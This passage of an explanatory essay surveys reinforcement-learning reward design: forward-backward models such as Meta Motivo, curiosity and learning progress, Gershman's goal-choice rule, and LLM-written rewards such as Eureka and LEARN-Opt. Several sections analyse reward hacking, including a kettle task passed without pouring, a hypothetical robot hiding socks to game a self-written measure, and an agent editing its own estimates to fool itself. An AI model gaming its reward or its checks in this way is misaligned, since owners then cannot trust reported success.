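A user can give the finished model a reward function, a pose to reach, or a motion to follow. The team tested it on 45 reward functions, 50 poses and 990 recordings that it had not trained on, and compared it with agents trained separately for each reward, pose or motion. A larger version had 288 million parameters instead of 25 million.

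| | Meta Motivo | Larger version | Agents trained per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total reward | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| Poses reached | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| New motions followed | 83% | 84% | 94% |

On reward tasks, the smaller model achieved 61% of the specialists' score and the larger one 72%. The gap is considerable, but the specialists had to train from scratch for every reward, while Meta Motivo needed about 12 seconds to compute $z$ and carry out the task. A planner with access to the true simulator scored somewhat higher than the smaller model but needed at least 30 minutes.

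Human evaluators also saw a smaller gap than the scores show. Fifty people who watched videos of the smaller model and the specialists judged the two about equally successful on the reward tasks. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialists in 4%. Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute this to underspecified rewards. A reward for moving forward leaves the specialist free to move in any style, as METRA's cheetah was when it rolled, but Meta Motivo's recordings give it a preference for human-like movement that nobody wrote into the reward.

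The recordings also limit what the model does well. It does poorly at movements on the ground, which are far from most of the recorded motions, and sometimes falls or stands up unnaturally. The team had also removed recordings that involved objects. Because $B$ and the policy receive information only about the model's own body, no reward function can make it fetch a sock.

### Onto a real robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They trained the policy in simulation with 40 recordings, each several minutes long, and varied masses, friction and sensor noise so that it would also work on the real robot. Operators then gave the robot rewards for speed, wrist height or pelvis height, and it walked, raised its arms or sat down without further training. Because $z$ is an average of reward times $B$, adding two rewards adds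 their task vectors. A reward for walking backwards plus one for raised arms made the robot do both.

BFM-Zero handled rewards worst of the three types of request. Compared with an idealised version that had full information and an unvarying simulator, it did 2.5% worse at following motions, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse on rewards. This is partly because the program estimates $z$ from a random sample of past states, so the same reward can lead to different policies. One arm-raising reward produced various ways to raise an arm, which Li and colleagues present as useful variety. For another reward, a few attempts scored very poorly. An operator who wants predictable behaviour would have to test the particular $z$, not just the reward function.

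Work in 2026 has extended the range of tasks people can specify, mostly by changing the networks' inputs. *S-BFM* (2026) adds the robot's position and heading, because BFM-Zero's task vectors did not encode the robot's location in the world. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-BFM*, add the position of a box and the contact between box and hands. Their robot carried the box successfully in 94.3% of attempts. After a fall it succeeded in 89.3%, compared with 1.3% for a system based on planning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P-BFM*, give the policy a depth camera but deliberately keep the terrain out of $B$, so the same walking reward always produces the same $z$. The policy uses the camera to select whether to climb a stair or cross a slope.

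Meanwhile, designers have begun adding their own rewards to training again. BFM-Zero penalises unsafe behaviour, such as pushing a joint to its limit, which could damage the robot. Wang and colleagues found that their robot drifted off course or stepped on the spot in front of obstacles, so they added rewards for following a given heading and speed. The robot recovered from pushes in 61.4% of tests on new motions when given both instructions, compared with 39.5% without the heading instruction. These additions are sensible, but they mean that people had already decided much about how the robot should move before any user made a request.

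### The reward still has to come from someone

Training in advance lets a person supply the reward afterward and test it quickly. If the first version makes the robot do something silly, the person can change the reward and watch the result within seconds. Sony's racing team had to retrain its agent to make such repairs, which would be far easier with this approach.

Training for every reward in advance doesn't make the reward more likely to be right. The theorem guarantees the best policy for the reward as written, so an ideal forward-backward agent with information about the socks would also keep dropping the same one into the basket. The human recordings would make it do so with natural movements. Developers can't test for such mistakes in advance because users write the rewards after training has finished. Tirinzoni and colleagues tested 45 rewards, but the method accepts any function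 of the state.

Longer tasks need more than one reward, because a single $z$ can't express "first lift the box, then put it down", for the same reason that an XLand goal can't refer to the past. Han and colleagues therefore wrote separate rewards for approaching, lifting, carrying, lowering and releasing the box, and the system switches between the corresponding task vectors according to distance, contact and progress. Their robot needed no retraining for these phases, but people still had to divide the task into steps and write a reward for each.

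## Agents that choose their own goals: learning progress and expected surprise

Meta Motivo's users supply a reward after training. An agent can also set its own goals during training, by picking a situation, trying to reach it and giving itself a reward when it succeeds. Designers then don't have to write a separate reward function for every skill, but they still have to decide how the agent picks its next goal. If they choose a bad rule, the agent may keep practising something it has already mastered or something it will never manage.

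### A goal as an input

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy receives a goal $g$ along with the current state. In the simplest version, the goal is a state and the reward is

$$R_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s = g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) define a goal more generally as a compact description, such as a target position, a picture or a sentence, and a function that measures progress towards the goal.

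XLand's agents also received their goals as inputs, but a program chose those goals. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", if it represents, generates and pursues its own goals.

Suppose the household robot can choose any arrangement of its room as a goal. If it chooses at random, it will spend most of its time on arrangements it can't produce, such as a sock on the ceiling. If it chooses whatever it does best, it will keep driving to its charging dock. Researchers faced a similar problem earlier when they tried to make agents curious.

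### Curiosity and the noisy TV

A curious agent trains a model $f$ to predict what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of the model's error:

$$r_t = \lVert f(s_t, a_t) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ turns the next camera image into a shorter list of numbers. As the model improves, familiar places bring less reward, so the agent moves on to others.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, most of them video games. One agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros., and with one choice of $\phi$, agents scored more game points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues suggest that this worked because designers lay out games so that players make progress by seeking new sights. If so, the agents benefited from the designers' judgement even though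 they weren't trained on the score.

Curiosity fails when the next observation is random, because the model keeps making errors however long it trains. Burda and colleagues had not seen this failure in the games, so they built a test for it. In a maze of nine rooms, the agent started in the room farthest from a goal worth 1 point. It never found the goal with that reward alone, but with curiosity added it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the TV to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

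One proposed defence is for the agent to predict only features of the world that it can influence, which would exclude leaves moving in the wind. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this doesn't help when the agent can influence the source of the noise, as when it has the remote control for a noisy TV.

An outcome can also be unpredictable without being random. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that might keep running into a wall because it can't predict exactly how it will bounce. The bounce follows the laws of mechanics, but the robot would need perfect knowledge of its own body and the wall to calculate it.

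### Rewarding improvement instead of error

Oudeyer and colleagues reward the decrease in error, known as learning progress. Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*, write it as

$$LP(t) = \bar{e}(t - \tau) - \bar{e}(t)$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average error over a short period and $\tau$ is how far back the comparison goes. If the error for grasping falls from 5 to 3, the progress is 2. For the noisy TV, the error might stay at about 7, so the progress is about zero. It is also zero for anything the model already predicts perfectly.

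Oudeyer and colleagues compare a robot's errors only in similar situations, even if these are far apart in time. Otherwise the robot could earn a reward by switching activities without learning anything. If its error is 0.8 when it grips objects and 0.2 when it follows a light, switching from gripping to following would lower its recent error by 0.6. They put a robot with this reward on a baby's play mat with several objects. It began with situations that were easy to learn, gradually moved to harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing.

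Measuring progress is harder than it looks from the formula. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested several rewards on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half has a fixed pattern of 200 pixels, while each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The table gives the model's average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps.

| Reward | Final error |
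|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Decrease in error after one update | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Error above an estimated noise floor | 1.86 |

The agent that sought errors soon spent all its time in the random half. More surprisingly, the agent rewarded for the decrease in error did worse than one that moved at random. Bhaskara and Wang explain that a single observation gives a very noisy measure of improvement. Their method, in the last row, trains a second network to predict how much error will remain in each cell and rewards the agent only for error above that level.

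The result counts against a cruder version of learning progress than that of Oudeyer and colleagues, who average over many errors. Random movement is also unusually effective on a grid without obstacles. Averaging does seem to matter. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, prove that measured progress can be negative even when the agent has learned something, if the current model is compared with only one earlier version. They compare the current error with an estimate of the earlier version's average error, and report that their agent explored more of a 3D maze than agents using previous methods.

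### Choosing among 25,000 goals

Learning progress can also measure how quickly an agent is getting better at reaching a goal. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to choose goals for a small language model that plays a text game called Little-Zoo. Each goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a set of objects. In 80% of the goals, the instruction can't be carried out with the objects provided. For example, a lion can grow only after other things have grown, and nothing grows without water.

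The program estimates the agent's chance of success at each goal, $C(g)$, and gives the goal a score of

$$ALP(g) = \left|\,C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)\,\right|$$

A goal whose estimate has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 scores 0.3, and one whose estimate has fallen from 0.9 to 0.7 scores 0.2, so the agent returns to skills it is forgetting. Mastered and impossible goals score close to zero. The program picks goals in proportion to their scores, but it also makes some random choices, because a goal the agent has never tried can't show any progress. The share of random choices starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

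The agent had 500,000 attempts for 25,000 goals, an average of 20 per goal, which is too few to judge each goal separately. So MAGELLAN uses a language model to estimate the chances of success. When the agent learns to grow one plant, the estimates for similar plants rise too.

In eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without help from experts that reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category of possible goal. The category of growing carnivores contained only about 25 goals, or 0.1% of the total, and a method that tracked every goal separately never mastered it. Another method learned faster than MAGELLAN, but the researchers had sorted the goals for it and put all the impossible ones in a single group, which it could easily avoid. Gaven and colleagues advise against applying their findings to open-ended learning in the real world, since they used small models and a carefully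 controlled game.

Learning progress can also improve the diversity methods. A DIAYN agent practises all its skills equally often, including those the classifier already recognises. Lintunen and colleagues instead have the agent favour the skills whose practice most improves the classifier's predictions across the whole set. With this method, a simulated cheetah learned 20 distinguishable skills sooner than with DIAYN.

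### Five criteria for choosing goals

MAGELLAN measures progress with a purpose-built estimator. In *Subjective functions*, the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman (2025) starts from the question "Where do objective functions come from?" and looks instead for a rule for choosing goals that an agent could apply using the value function it already has. He calls the rule a subjective function because it depends on the agent's own state, including what the agent expects, so two robots in the same room may choose different goals.

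Gershman accepts that, in a narrow technical sense, any such rule is as good as any other. He prefers rules that meet five intuitive criteria:

- Coverage: the agent should learn to reach a broad range of goals and not cycle through a few.
- Efficiency: it should favour goals it can achieve now and move on once it has achieved them.
- Compatibility: the rule should reuse calculations that the agent already makes when it pursues a goal.
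- Resistance to self-deception: an agent that chooses its own rewards should not be able to declare everything wonderful and stop there.
- Robustness: the rule should not depend on awkward design choices, such as whether hunger counts as part of the state.

Gershman proposes that the agent choose goals that will turn out better than it expects. A robot that instead chose the goal with the highest value would fail the coverage criterion, because it would keep returning to the nearest easy goal.

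### From surprise to underestimated value

While the agent pursues a goal, it compares its value estimate $\hat{V}_g$ at each step with what happens next. The difference is the reward prediction error:

$$\delta_t = R_g(s_t) + \gamma \hat{V}_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}_g(s_t)$$

Suppose the robot is trying to put a sock in the basket and its estimate is 0.2. It gets a good grip on the sock, and the estimate rises to 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no reward yet, $\delta$ is $0.99 \times 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.295$, so the surprise is positive.

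The expected prediction error is the average discounted total of these surprises from the starting state $s_0$:

$$U_g(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \delta_t\right]$$

Writing out the first two terms of the sum gives

$$\big[R_g(s_0) + \gamma \hat{V}_g(s_1) - \hat{V}_g(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[R_g(s_1) + \gamma \hat{V}_g(s_2) - \hat{V}_g(s_1)\big] + \dots$$

The term $\gamma \hat{V}_g(s_1)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The same happens to every later estimate, as it did to the intermediate positions in METRA's total reward. Only the discounted rewards and $-\hat{V}_g(s_0)$ are left. The average of the discounted rewards is the true value $V_g(s_0)$, so

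$$U_g(s_0) = V_g(s_0) - \hat{V}_g(s_0)$$

The expected surprise is therefore the amount by which the agent underestimates the goal's value. The derivation assumes that the estimate $\hat{V}_g$ stays fixed, or changes only slowly, while the agent adds up its surprises. Otherwise the terms would come from different versions of $\hat{V}_g$ and not cancel exactly. The estimate must also be bounded, so that the leftover term shrinks to zero.

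### Four goals for a robot

Suppose an attempt ends as soon as the robot reaches its goal. The value of a goal then lies between 0 and 1 and is roughly the chance of success, minus a small amount for the time taken. The numbers below are invented.

| Goal | True value $V$ | Estimate $\hat{V}$ | $V - \hat{V}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dock (mastered) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Put a sock in the basket (learnable) | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.40 |
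| Touch the ceiling lamp (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the stiff door (overrated) | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.40 |

The robot chooses the sock. Once practice has raised its estimate to the true value, the goal scores zero and the robot moves on.

If the rule used the size of the surprise and ignored its sign, the door would also score 0.40. Gershman keeps the sign so that the agent doesn't seek out disappointments. This also makes a noisy TV much less attractive to the agent. If a goal depends on a coin toss, its value and its estimate both settle near 0.5, and the good and bad surprises cancel out.

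The sign has a disadvantage, though. The robot avoids the door because it overestimates its chance of success, so it never practises opening doors and never corrects that estimate. An optimistic agent may therefore neglect skills it could learn, which conflicts with the coverage criterion.

A bigger difficulty is that the robot has only its estimates. If it knew the true values, it would correct its estimates and every difference would disappear. Gershman recognises that the rule requires the robot to predict which goals will bring pleasant surprises, but he doesn't specify how to train a predictor for this. One option is to record past surprises for each kind of goal, which would make the method similar to MAGELLAN.

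The score also depends on which policy the true value refers to. Suppose the robot can't fold a towel, correctly expects to fail, and would learn how with an hour's practice. Under its present policy, folding the towel scores $0 - 0 = 0$, the same as touching the lamp. Folding scores highly if the true value refers to the policy the robot would have after practice, but to compute that score the robot would have to predict its own learning.

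Gershman says the framework is "not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm". His paper contains no simulations, and he leaves open which settings would work and whether the approach could handle a vast number of goals.

### Children who jump for pencils

Gershman's evidence comes from psychology. He describes experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz with children aged four and five. In one, some pencils on a wall were within easy reach and others required a jump. Most children told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, but those invited to play a game to get a pencil preferred to jump.

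In another experiment, a box of stickers stood at the end of a spiral made of tape and coloured dots. Children who were told to fetch the stickers all walked straight to the box, but most of those who were told to play followed the spiral. Once they had chosen an odd goal, they pursued it efficiently. Gershman suggests that the children chose goals with less predictable outcomes, from which they learned more about how well they could jump or follow a line.

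This fits his rule, but it also fits learning progress or a liking for physical challenge. The invitation to play may also have suggested to the children that the easy way wasn't wanted. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to measure how well each child expected to do and check whether the child chose the most underestimated goal.

Some of Gershman's other evidence depends on assumptions about what people and animals expect. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic tests, which his rule predicts for optimists. In another study, pigeons preferred an option with half as much food if coloured lights signalled in advance whether food was coming, which the rule predicts for pessimists. Gershman uses the delay before the food arrives to explain why the pigeons might be pessimistic. But because the rule can explain both seeking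 and avoiding information, neither result strongly supports it without an independent measure of expectations.

### Can the agent fool itself?

Gershman argues that his rule is hard to game. An agent that declared every state rewarding would soon learn to expect the reward, and its surprise would fall to zero. It could keep its surprises large by learning slowly, but it would then collect less value.

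Declaring everything rewarding produces no surprise once the value estimates have caught up, but until then the surprise may be very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1 point at every step, the true value is 100, while a new estimate may start at zero. An agent could keep generating this surprise by inventing goals that are only trivially new, such as standing a millimetre further to the left each time. This would stop working only if the value function treated all these positions as nearly the same goal. DIAYN had a similar weakness when it counted 50 slightly different leg positions as 50 skills.

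The argument about slow learning is weaker. Gershman suggests combining value and surprise, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha V_g + (1 - \alpha)\,U_g = V_g - (1 - \alpha)\,\hat{V}_g$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the dock scores 0.475 and the sock 0.50, so the robot still practises with the sock. If the robot could reset its estimate for the dock to zero, the dock would score 0.95, and the robot would still drive there just as well because the estimate is separate from the policy. For every $\alpha$ below 1, a lower estimate raises the score. Slow learning reduces the value only if the robot still needs the estimate to improve its policy, which it doesn't for a mastered goal.

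The robot is protected because it chooses only goals and actions, while its designer controls how the estimates change. An agent that could edit its own memory or learning rate would not have this protection. Gershman suggests in a footnote that people may differ in $\alpha$ and therefore in how easily they deceive themselves.

### What the designer still decides

In Gershman's formula, every goal is a state, so the designer's description of the state determines which goals the agent can choose. If the description doesn't record whether a cup is clean, a robot can't choose clean cups as a goal. He concludes that his rule is robust to the choice of state description, but he gives specific arguments only for the other four criteria. Gaven and colleagues likewise wrote Little-Zoo's goals and the test for success. A language model could propose goals the designer hadn't thought of, but someone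 would still have to choose the model and decide how to check whether the agent succeeded.

The designer also decides that broad coverage is good. Gershman justifies this by the view that general intelligence requires it, which is reasonable, but an owner may not want a robot that can bring about every possible state of the kitchen. Those states include smashed plates, and if the robot underestimates how easily it can smash one, the rule would lead it to try. Gershman notes that an animal that enjoyed falling off cliffs would not survive long, but natural selection has not shaped a robot's goals, so its designer would have to exclude the harmful ones.

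Even a harmless set of goals would not be enough to make the robot useful. It would practise washing dishes only until it could predict the result. Adding value to the rule, as in the combined formula, would not solve this, because every goal gives the same reward of 1 point, so clean dishes count no more than reaching the dock. An owner who wants clean dishes every evening has to set that goal herself.

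## Reward code written by a language model: Eureka

An owner can ask for clean dishes in one sentence, but a training algorithm needs a reward function. Large language models can write one as a program. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) combined this ability with search. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write many candidate reward functions for each task, and a human-written fitness function to choose which one to keep.

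### From source code to trained agent

The search repeats a short cycle:

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the agent observes, such as joint angles and object positions. It leaves out any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code, a short description of the task and some general tips on writing rewards.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of one another.
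3. A new agent trains on each program that runs without errors.
4. The fitness function scores each trained agent on the task itself.
5. The system takes the best candidate and writes a summary of its training, which lists the fitness and the value of every part of the reward at regular intervals.
6. GPT-4 receives this candidate and its summary, and writes 16 revised programs.

After five rounds, the system keeps the best program from any round. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times per task, producing up to 400 candidates. Writing 16 programs per round also protects against faulty code. If seven out of ten programs crashed, all 16 would crash only 0.3% of the time.

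Eureka addresses the same formal problem that Singh, Lewis and Barto defined for their hungry-thirsty agents. But nobody can try every possible Python program, so Eureka relies on GPT-4 to propose sensible ones.

### One revision

Suppose the household robot has to put a sock in the basket, and its fitness is 1 if the sock is there at the end of the attempt. The model's first program might look like this (the example is invented):

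```python
def compute_reward(gripper, sock, basket):
    reach = -distance(gripper, sock)
    carry = exp(-20 * distance(sock, basket))
    return reach + carry
```

The summary then reports that `reach` rose from −1.50 to −0.05 during training, while `carry` and the success rate stayed at 0.00. The robot has learned to hold its gripper next to the sock and nothing else. With the sock 2 metres from the basket, `carry` is $e^{-40}$, and moving the sock 10 centimetres closer makes no noticeable difference. The model might respond with this revision:

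```python
def compute_reward(gripper, sock, basket, sock_in_basket):
    reach = -0.2 * distance(gripper, sock)
    carry = exp(-1 * distance(sock, basket))
    done = 5.0 * sock_in_basket
    return reach + carry + done
```

The same 10 centimetres now raise `carry` from 0.135 to 0.150, which is enough to learn from. The new `done` term gives a reward for every step that the sock stays in the basket, so the robot gains nothing by taking it out again. The language model could not have worked out which line to change from a success rate of zero.

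GPT-4's real revisions were not always so sound. In one of the paper's examples, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. For any speed $\omega$ above 5, the code subtracts

$$e^{-10(\omega - 5)}$$

This is almost 1 just above the threshold, 0.007 at a speed of 5.5 and practically zero at 10, so the fastest spinning receives almost no penalty. The code does nearly the opposite of what GPT-4 said it would. The fitness score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, but each score came from a single training run, so the gain may be due to chance. Ma and colleagues rightly count readable code as an advantage over a neural network that outputs a reward. But Eureka selects programs by their results, so a wrong explanation can go unnoticed unless somebody checks the code.

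### Results on 29 tasks

The 29 tasks involved ten kinds of simulated robot and came from two public benchmarks. Nine were from NVIDIA's Isaac Gym and included balancing a pole, flying a quadcopter and running. The other 20 were from the Bidexterous Manipulation benchmark and required a pair of robot hands to do things like throw and catch an object or open a bottle.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat the expert rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, for a total of 24 of 29, or 83%. The paper's abstract says Eureka "outperforms human experts" on 83% of the tasks, but that figure appears to include ties.

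The paper also reports an average normalised improvement of 52%. Its normalised score is

$$\frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{Sparse}}{\left|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}\right|}$$

where each term is the fitness of agents trained on that reward, and "Sparse" means training on the fitness function directly. If Sparse reaches 2, the expert reward 6 and Eureka's reward 8, the score is 1.5, or 50% better than the expert. Before averaging, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3. The upper limit is sensible, because one reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98 and could have dominated the average. The lower limit would hide how badly Eureka did on any task where it fell behind Sparse.

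The benchmarks' developers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to suit the expert rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka also had the advantage of selecting its rewards from hundreds of candidates with the same fitness function later used to evaluate them, while the experts' rewards went through no such search in the experiment.

Ma and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method:

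- When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores and no values for the parts of the reward, the average score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%. The loss was larger for robots with many joints.
- Writing 32 programs in a single round did worse than writing 16 and then 16 revisions.
- The weaker GPT-3.5 produced worse rewards than GPT-4, but they still matched or beat the expert rewards on most Isaac tasks.

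Ma and colleagues also tried starting the search from the expert's reward instead of GPT-4's first attempt. On every task they tried, this gave better results than either the expert's reward alone or the normal search. They suggest that people are good at knowing which variables matter but less good at combining them into a reward.

The best-known result is a simulated hand that spins a pen between its fingers. The agent first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, using a reward from Eureka, and then trained on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin. Agents that skipped either stage could not complete one spin. GPT-4 wrote the reward, but people divided the task into stages and specified the sequence.

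### People wrote both yardsticks

The expert rewards came from the researchers who designed the benchmark tasks. The benchmarks also supplied the fitness functions. In the pole-balancing task, fitness is how long the pole stays up. For most two-handed tasks, it is 1 if some distance or angle passes a threshold and 0 otherwise.

One of these thresholds is a poor match for its task. According to its description, the kettle task is to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The fitness function counts a success when the spout is within 0.05 simulator units of the bucket and doesn't check whether any water leaves the kettle, so a robot can pass without tipping it. Starting from the expert's reward, one round of Eureka raised the success rate on this task from 11% to 91%. The robot got much better at holding the spout near the bucket, but it may not have learned to pour.

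The running humanoid's fitness function is also incomplete, since it measures only forward progress. Ma and colleagues repeated the search with a person's plain-language comments in place of the automatic summary. Twenty students compared videos of the two results, and a large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, which ran a little slower but more stably.

Text2Reward also uses a language model to write reward code. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, describe it as generating code from a user's instructions and the environment's source code, then refining the code with continuing human feedback. A person can notice faults that no fitness function measures, but must keep watching the robot to do so.

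### Two kinds of circularity

GPT-4 writes Eureka's reward functions, but Eureka keeps only those that score well on a human-written measure. The people who designed the benchmark chose the goals, such as having the robot hold a kettle near a bucket. Like the earlier searches, Eureka can't correct a mistake in the measure.

Eureka still saves a lot of work. In a survey cited by Ma and colleagues, 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were not as good as they could be.

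If the language model also wrote the fitness function, no human-written program would remain as an independent check on the reward. Suppose a robot's owner asks for a tidy floor, and the model interprets this as a floor where the camera sees no socks. It writes a fitness function that counts visible socks and a reward function for reducing that number. The robot pushes the socks under the sofa and receives a high reward, and this reward function scores best on the fitness function. More rounds of search would make the robot faster at hiding socks without correcting the error.

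The simulator still exposes programs that crash and rewards from which no agent can learn. A candidate reward meant to get the floor cleared will score low if the agent trained on it leaves every sock in view. But these tests only check the reward against the measure the language model wrote, so they can't show whether that measure matches what the owner wanted.

### LEARN-Opt writes its own measure

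Cardenoso and Caarls built a system of this kind, called LEARN-Opt. It receives a written description of the robot and a one-sentence objective, but no source code or fitness function. A language model writes eight reward programs, and an agent trains on each. The system records the agents' observations and actions in a table.

The system then prompts the model to reason about what good behaviour would look like and propose a way to measure it. In a second prompt, it has the model turn the proposal into a program that scores the recorded data and write another program that ranks the candidates. The system does this three times to produce three "analysers", which choose the best candidate by majority vote. It gives the winner and its scores back to the model for the next round, and uses the same analysers to evaluate all later candidates.

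Voting helps if the analysers make different mistakes. If each of the three were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Voting wouldn't help if all three misread the objective in the same way, which is a real risk when the same model writes all three from the same description.

Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and a version of Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. They trained new agents on each run's final reward and scored them with metrics they had written themselves. The table gives results on random seeds that the search had not used.

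| Task | Original reward | Eureka, average | Eureka, best | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
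| Pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |

LEARN-Opt has no human-written fitness function, yet its best reward beat Eureka's best on three tasks and lost on two, although many of the differences are within the margin of error. For both methods, however, the average result was worse than the original reward on all five tasks. Each reward in these averages had already won a search over 40 candidates. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users need to run the search many times and keep the best result.

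That advice brings back the problem LEARN-Opt was meant to solve, because someone has to decide which of the ten results is best. In the experiment, the researchers used their own metrics to decide. Without those metrics, a user who ran LEARN-Opt once would probably have got a worse reward than the one that came with the simulator.

Cardenoso and Caarls also used their own metrics to choose the number of analysers in LEARN-Opt. They checked how often the system picked the same winner as those metrics across 150 sets of recorded results from three of the tasks. Agreement improved up to three analysers and fell when each analyser used more metrics, so they chose three analysers with one metric each.

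Replacing the model's measures with human ones throughout the search raised the ant's average speed from 5.30 to 7.01 and made it vary much less between runs. The quadcopter also improved, the humanoid and the cabinet hardly changed, and the pole got worse. A human measure therefore makes the result much more dependable on some tasks, but it isn't always better than the model's.

The written descriptions also contain human standards. In the cabinet's description, the drawer counts as open, and the task as a success, when the drawer's joint position exceeds 0.35. The researchers' metric for this task uses the same threshold. The model still had to turn the description into code, but a person had already defined success. The pole's description also defines upright as an angle of zero.

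Eureka received source code instead of these descriptions, and Cardenoso and Caarls attribute its failure on the cabinet task to missing information about the goal. LEARN-Opt may therefore have done better there because it received better information. Descriptions can also contain mistakes. The humanoid's description lists 36 observations, the correct number for the ant, but the paper's table lists 75 for the humanoid. Nobody tested whether this error affected the results.

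### Who supplies the measure in 2026?

Much of the later work improves the search but still judges rewards by a human-specified measure. Eureka builds each round on the best candidate from the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead stores every reward function and its training results in a tree. The search can return to any branch, combine parts of several good rewards, or prompt the model for a reward that differs from all of them.

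RF-Agent uses the model's own judgement for one purpose. Early candidates for a hard task may all score close to zero, so the search can't rank them by score. The model therefore estimates how likely each reward is to produce an expert-level agent, and the search favours those with high estimates. It gives these estimates less weight as it goes on. The main score is still the task's evaluation metric, which people had already written for these benchmarks.

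*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far and uses the language model in three roles: proposing unusual rewards, making cautious repairs, and combining successful rewards. The measure of success again comes from the benchmark. On six Isaac Gym tasks, with the same language model for every method, the average normalised score was 1.46 for Eureka, 2.15 for RF-Agent and 2.49 for R2E, where 1 is the score of the expert reward.

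These averages depend heavily on the cabinet task, where the expert reward succeeds only 12% of the time and R2E's succeeds every time. R2E scores about 8.1 on that task. Without that task, the averages computed from the paper's figures fall to about 1.13 for Eureka, 1.26 for RF-Agent and 1.36 for R2E. The methods rank in the same order, but their advantage over human experts is much smaller.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human measure during the search. It targets movements that people find easier to recognise than to define. For example, a four-legged robot told to trot may earn plenty of reward for moving forwards while pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the back ones. A model that can interpret video examines recordings of each trained agent and describes how its movement differs from the request. Other prompts use these descriptions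 to decide which earlier reward to revise and how. At the end, the system picks the agent whose description best matches the request.

The search is therefore circular in the second sense, but the researchers also checked its results from outside with simulator measurements and human raters. These checks did not always agree with the video model about which method was better. For an ant-like robot told to crawl sideways like a crab, the video model rated ROOT's agent 4.44 out of 5 and Text2Reward's 2.72. A measure based on foot contacts gave Text2Reward 65% and ROOT 48%, although Text2Reward's result varied a lot between seeds. Foot contacts don't capture posture, so the video model's ranking may have been right.

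People preferred ROOT's agents in 51% to 63% of paired comparisons, depending on the comparison, and the lower figure is close to chance. This modestly supports the video model's judgement, and the evidence exists only because ROOT included a human evaluation after the search had ended.

### Is borrowed knowledge a weakness?

A defender of these methods could reply that people use a language model in order to borrow human knowledge. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) notes that reinforcement learning usually lacks the broad knowledge of the world that such models can provide. An agent trained from scratch starts without the knowledge that fingertips should be near an object before the hand turns it, but GPT-4 could include this in its first attempt at a reward function.

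The reply is convincing for knowledge about how to do a task. If the model's code rewards keeping the fingertips close and this doesn't help, training exposes the mistake as long as the fitness function is sound. The reply is less convincing for knowledge about what counts as success, because in a system like LEARN-Opt no later step tests it. A model's definition of a tidy room may match what most people mean, which is a reasonable starting point, but a particular owner may want the books left open on the desk.

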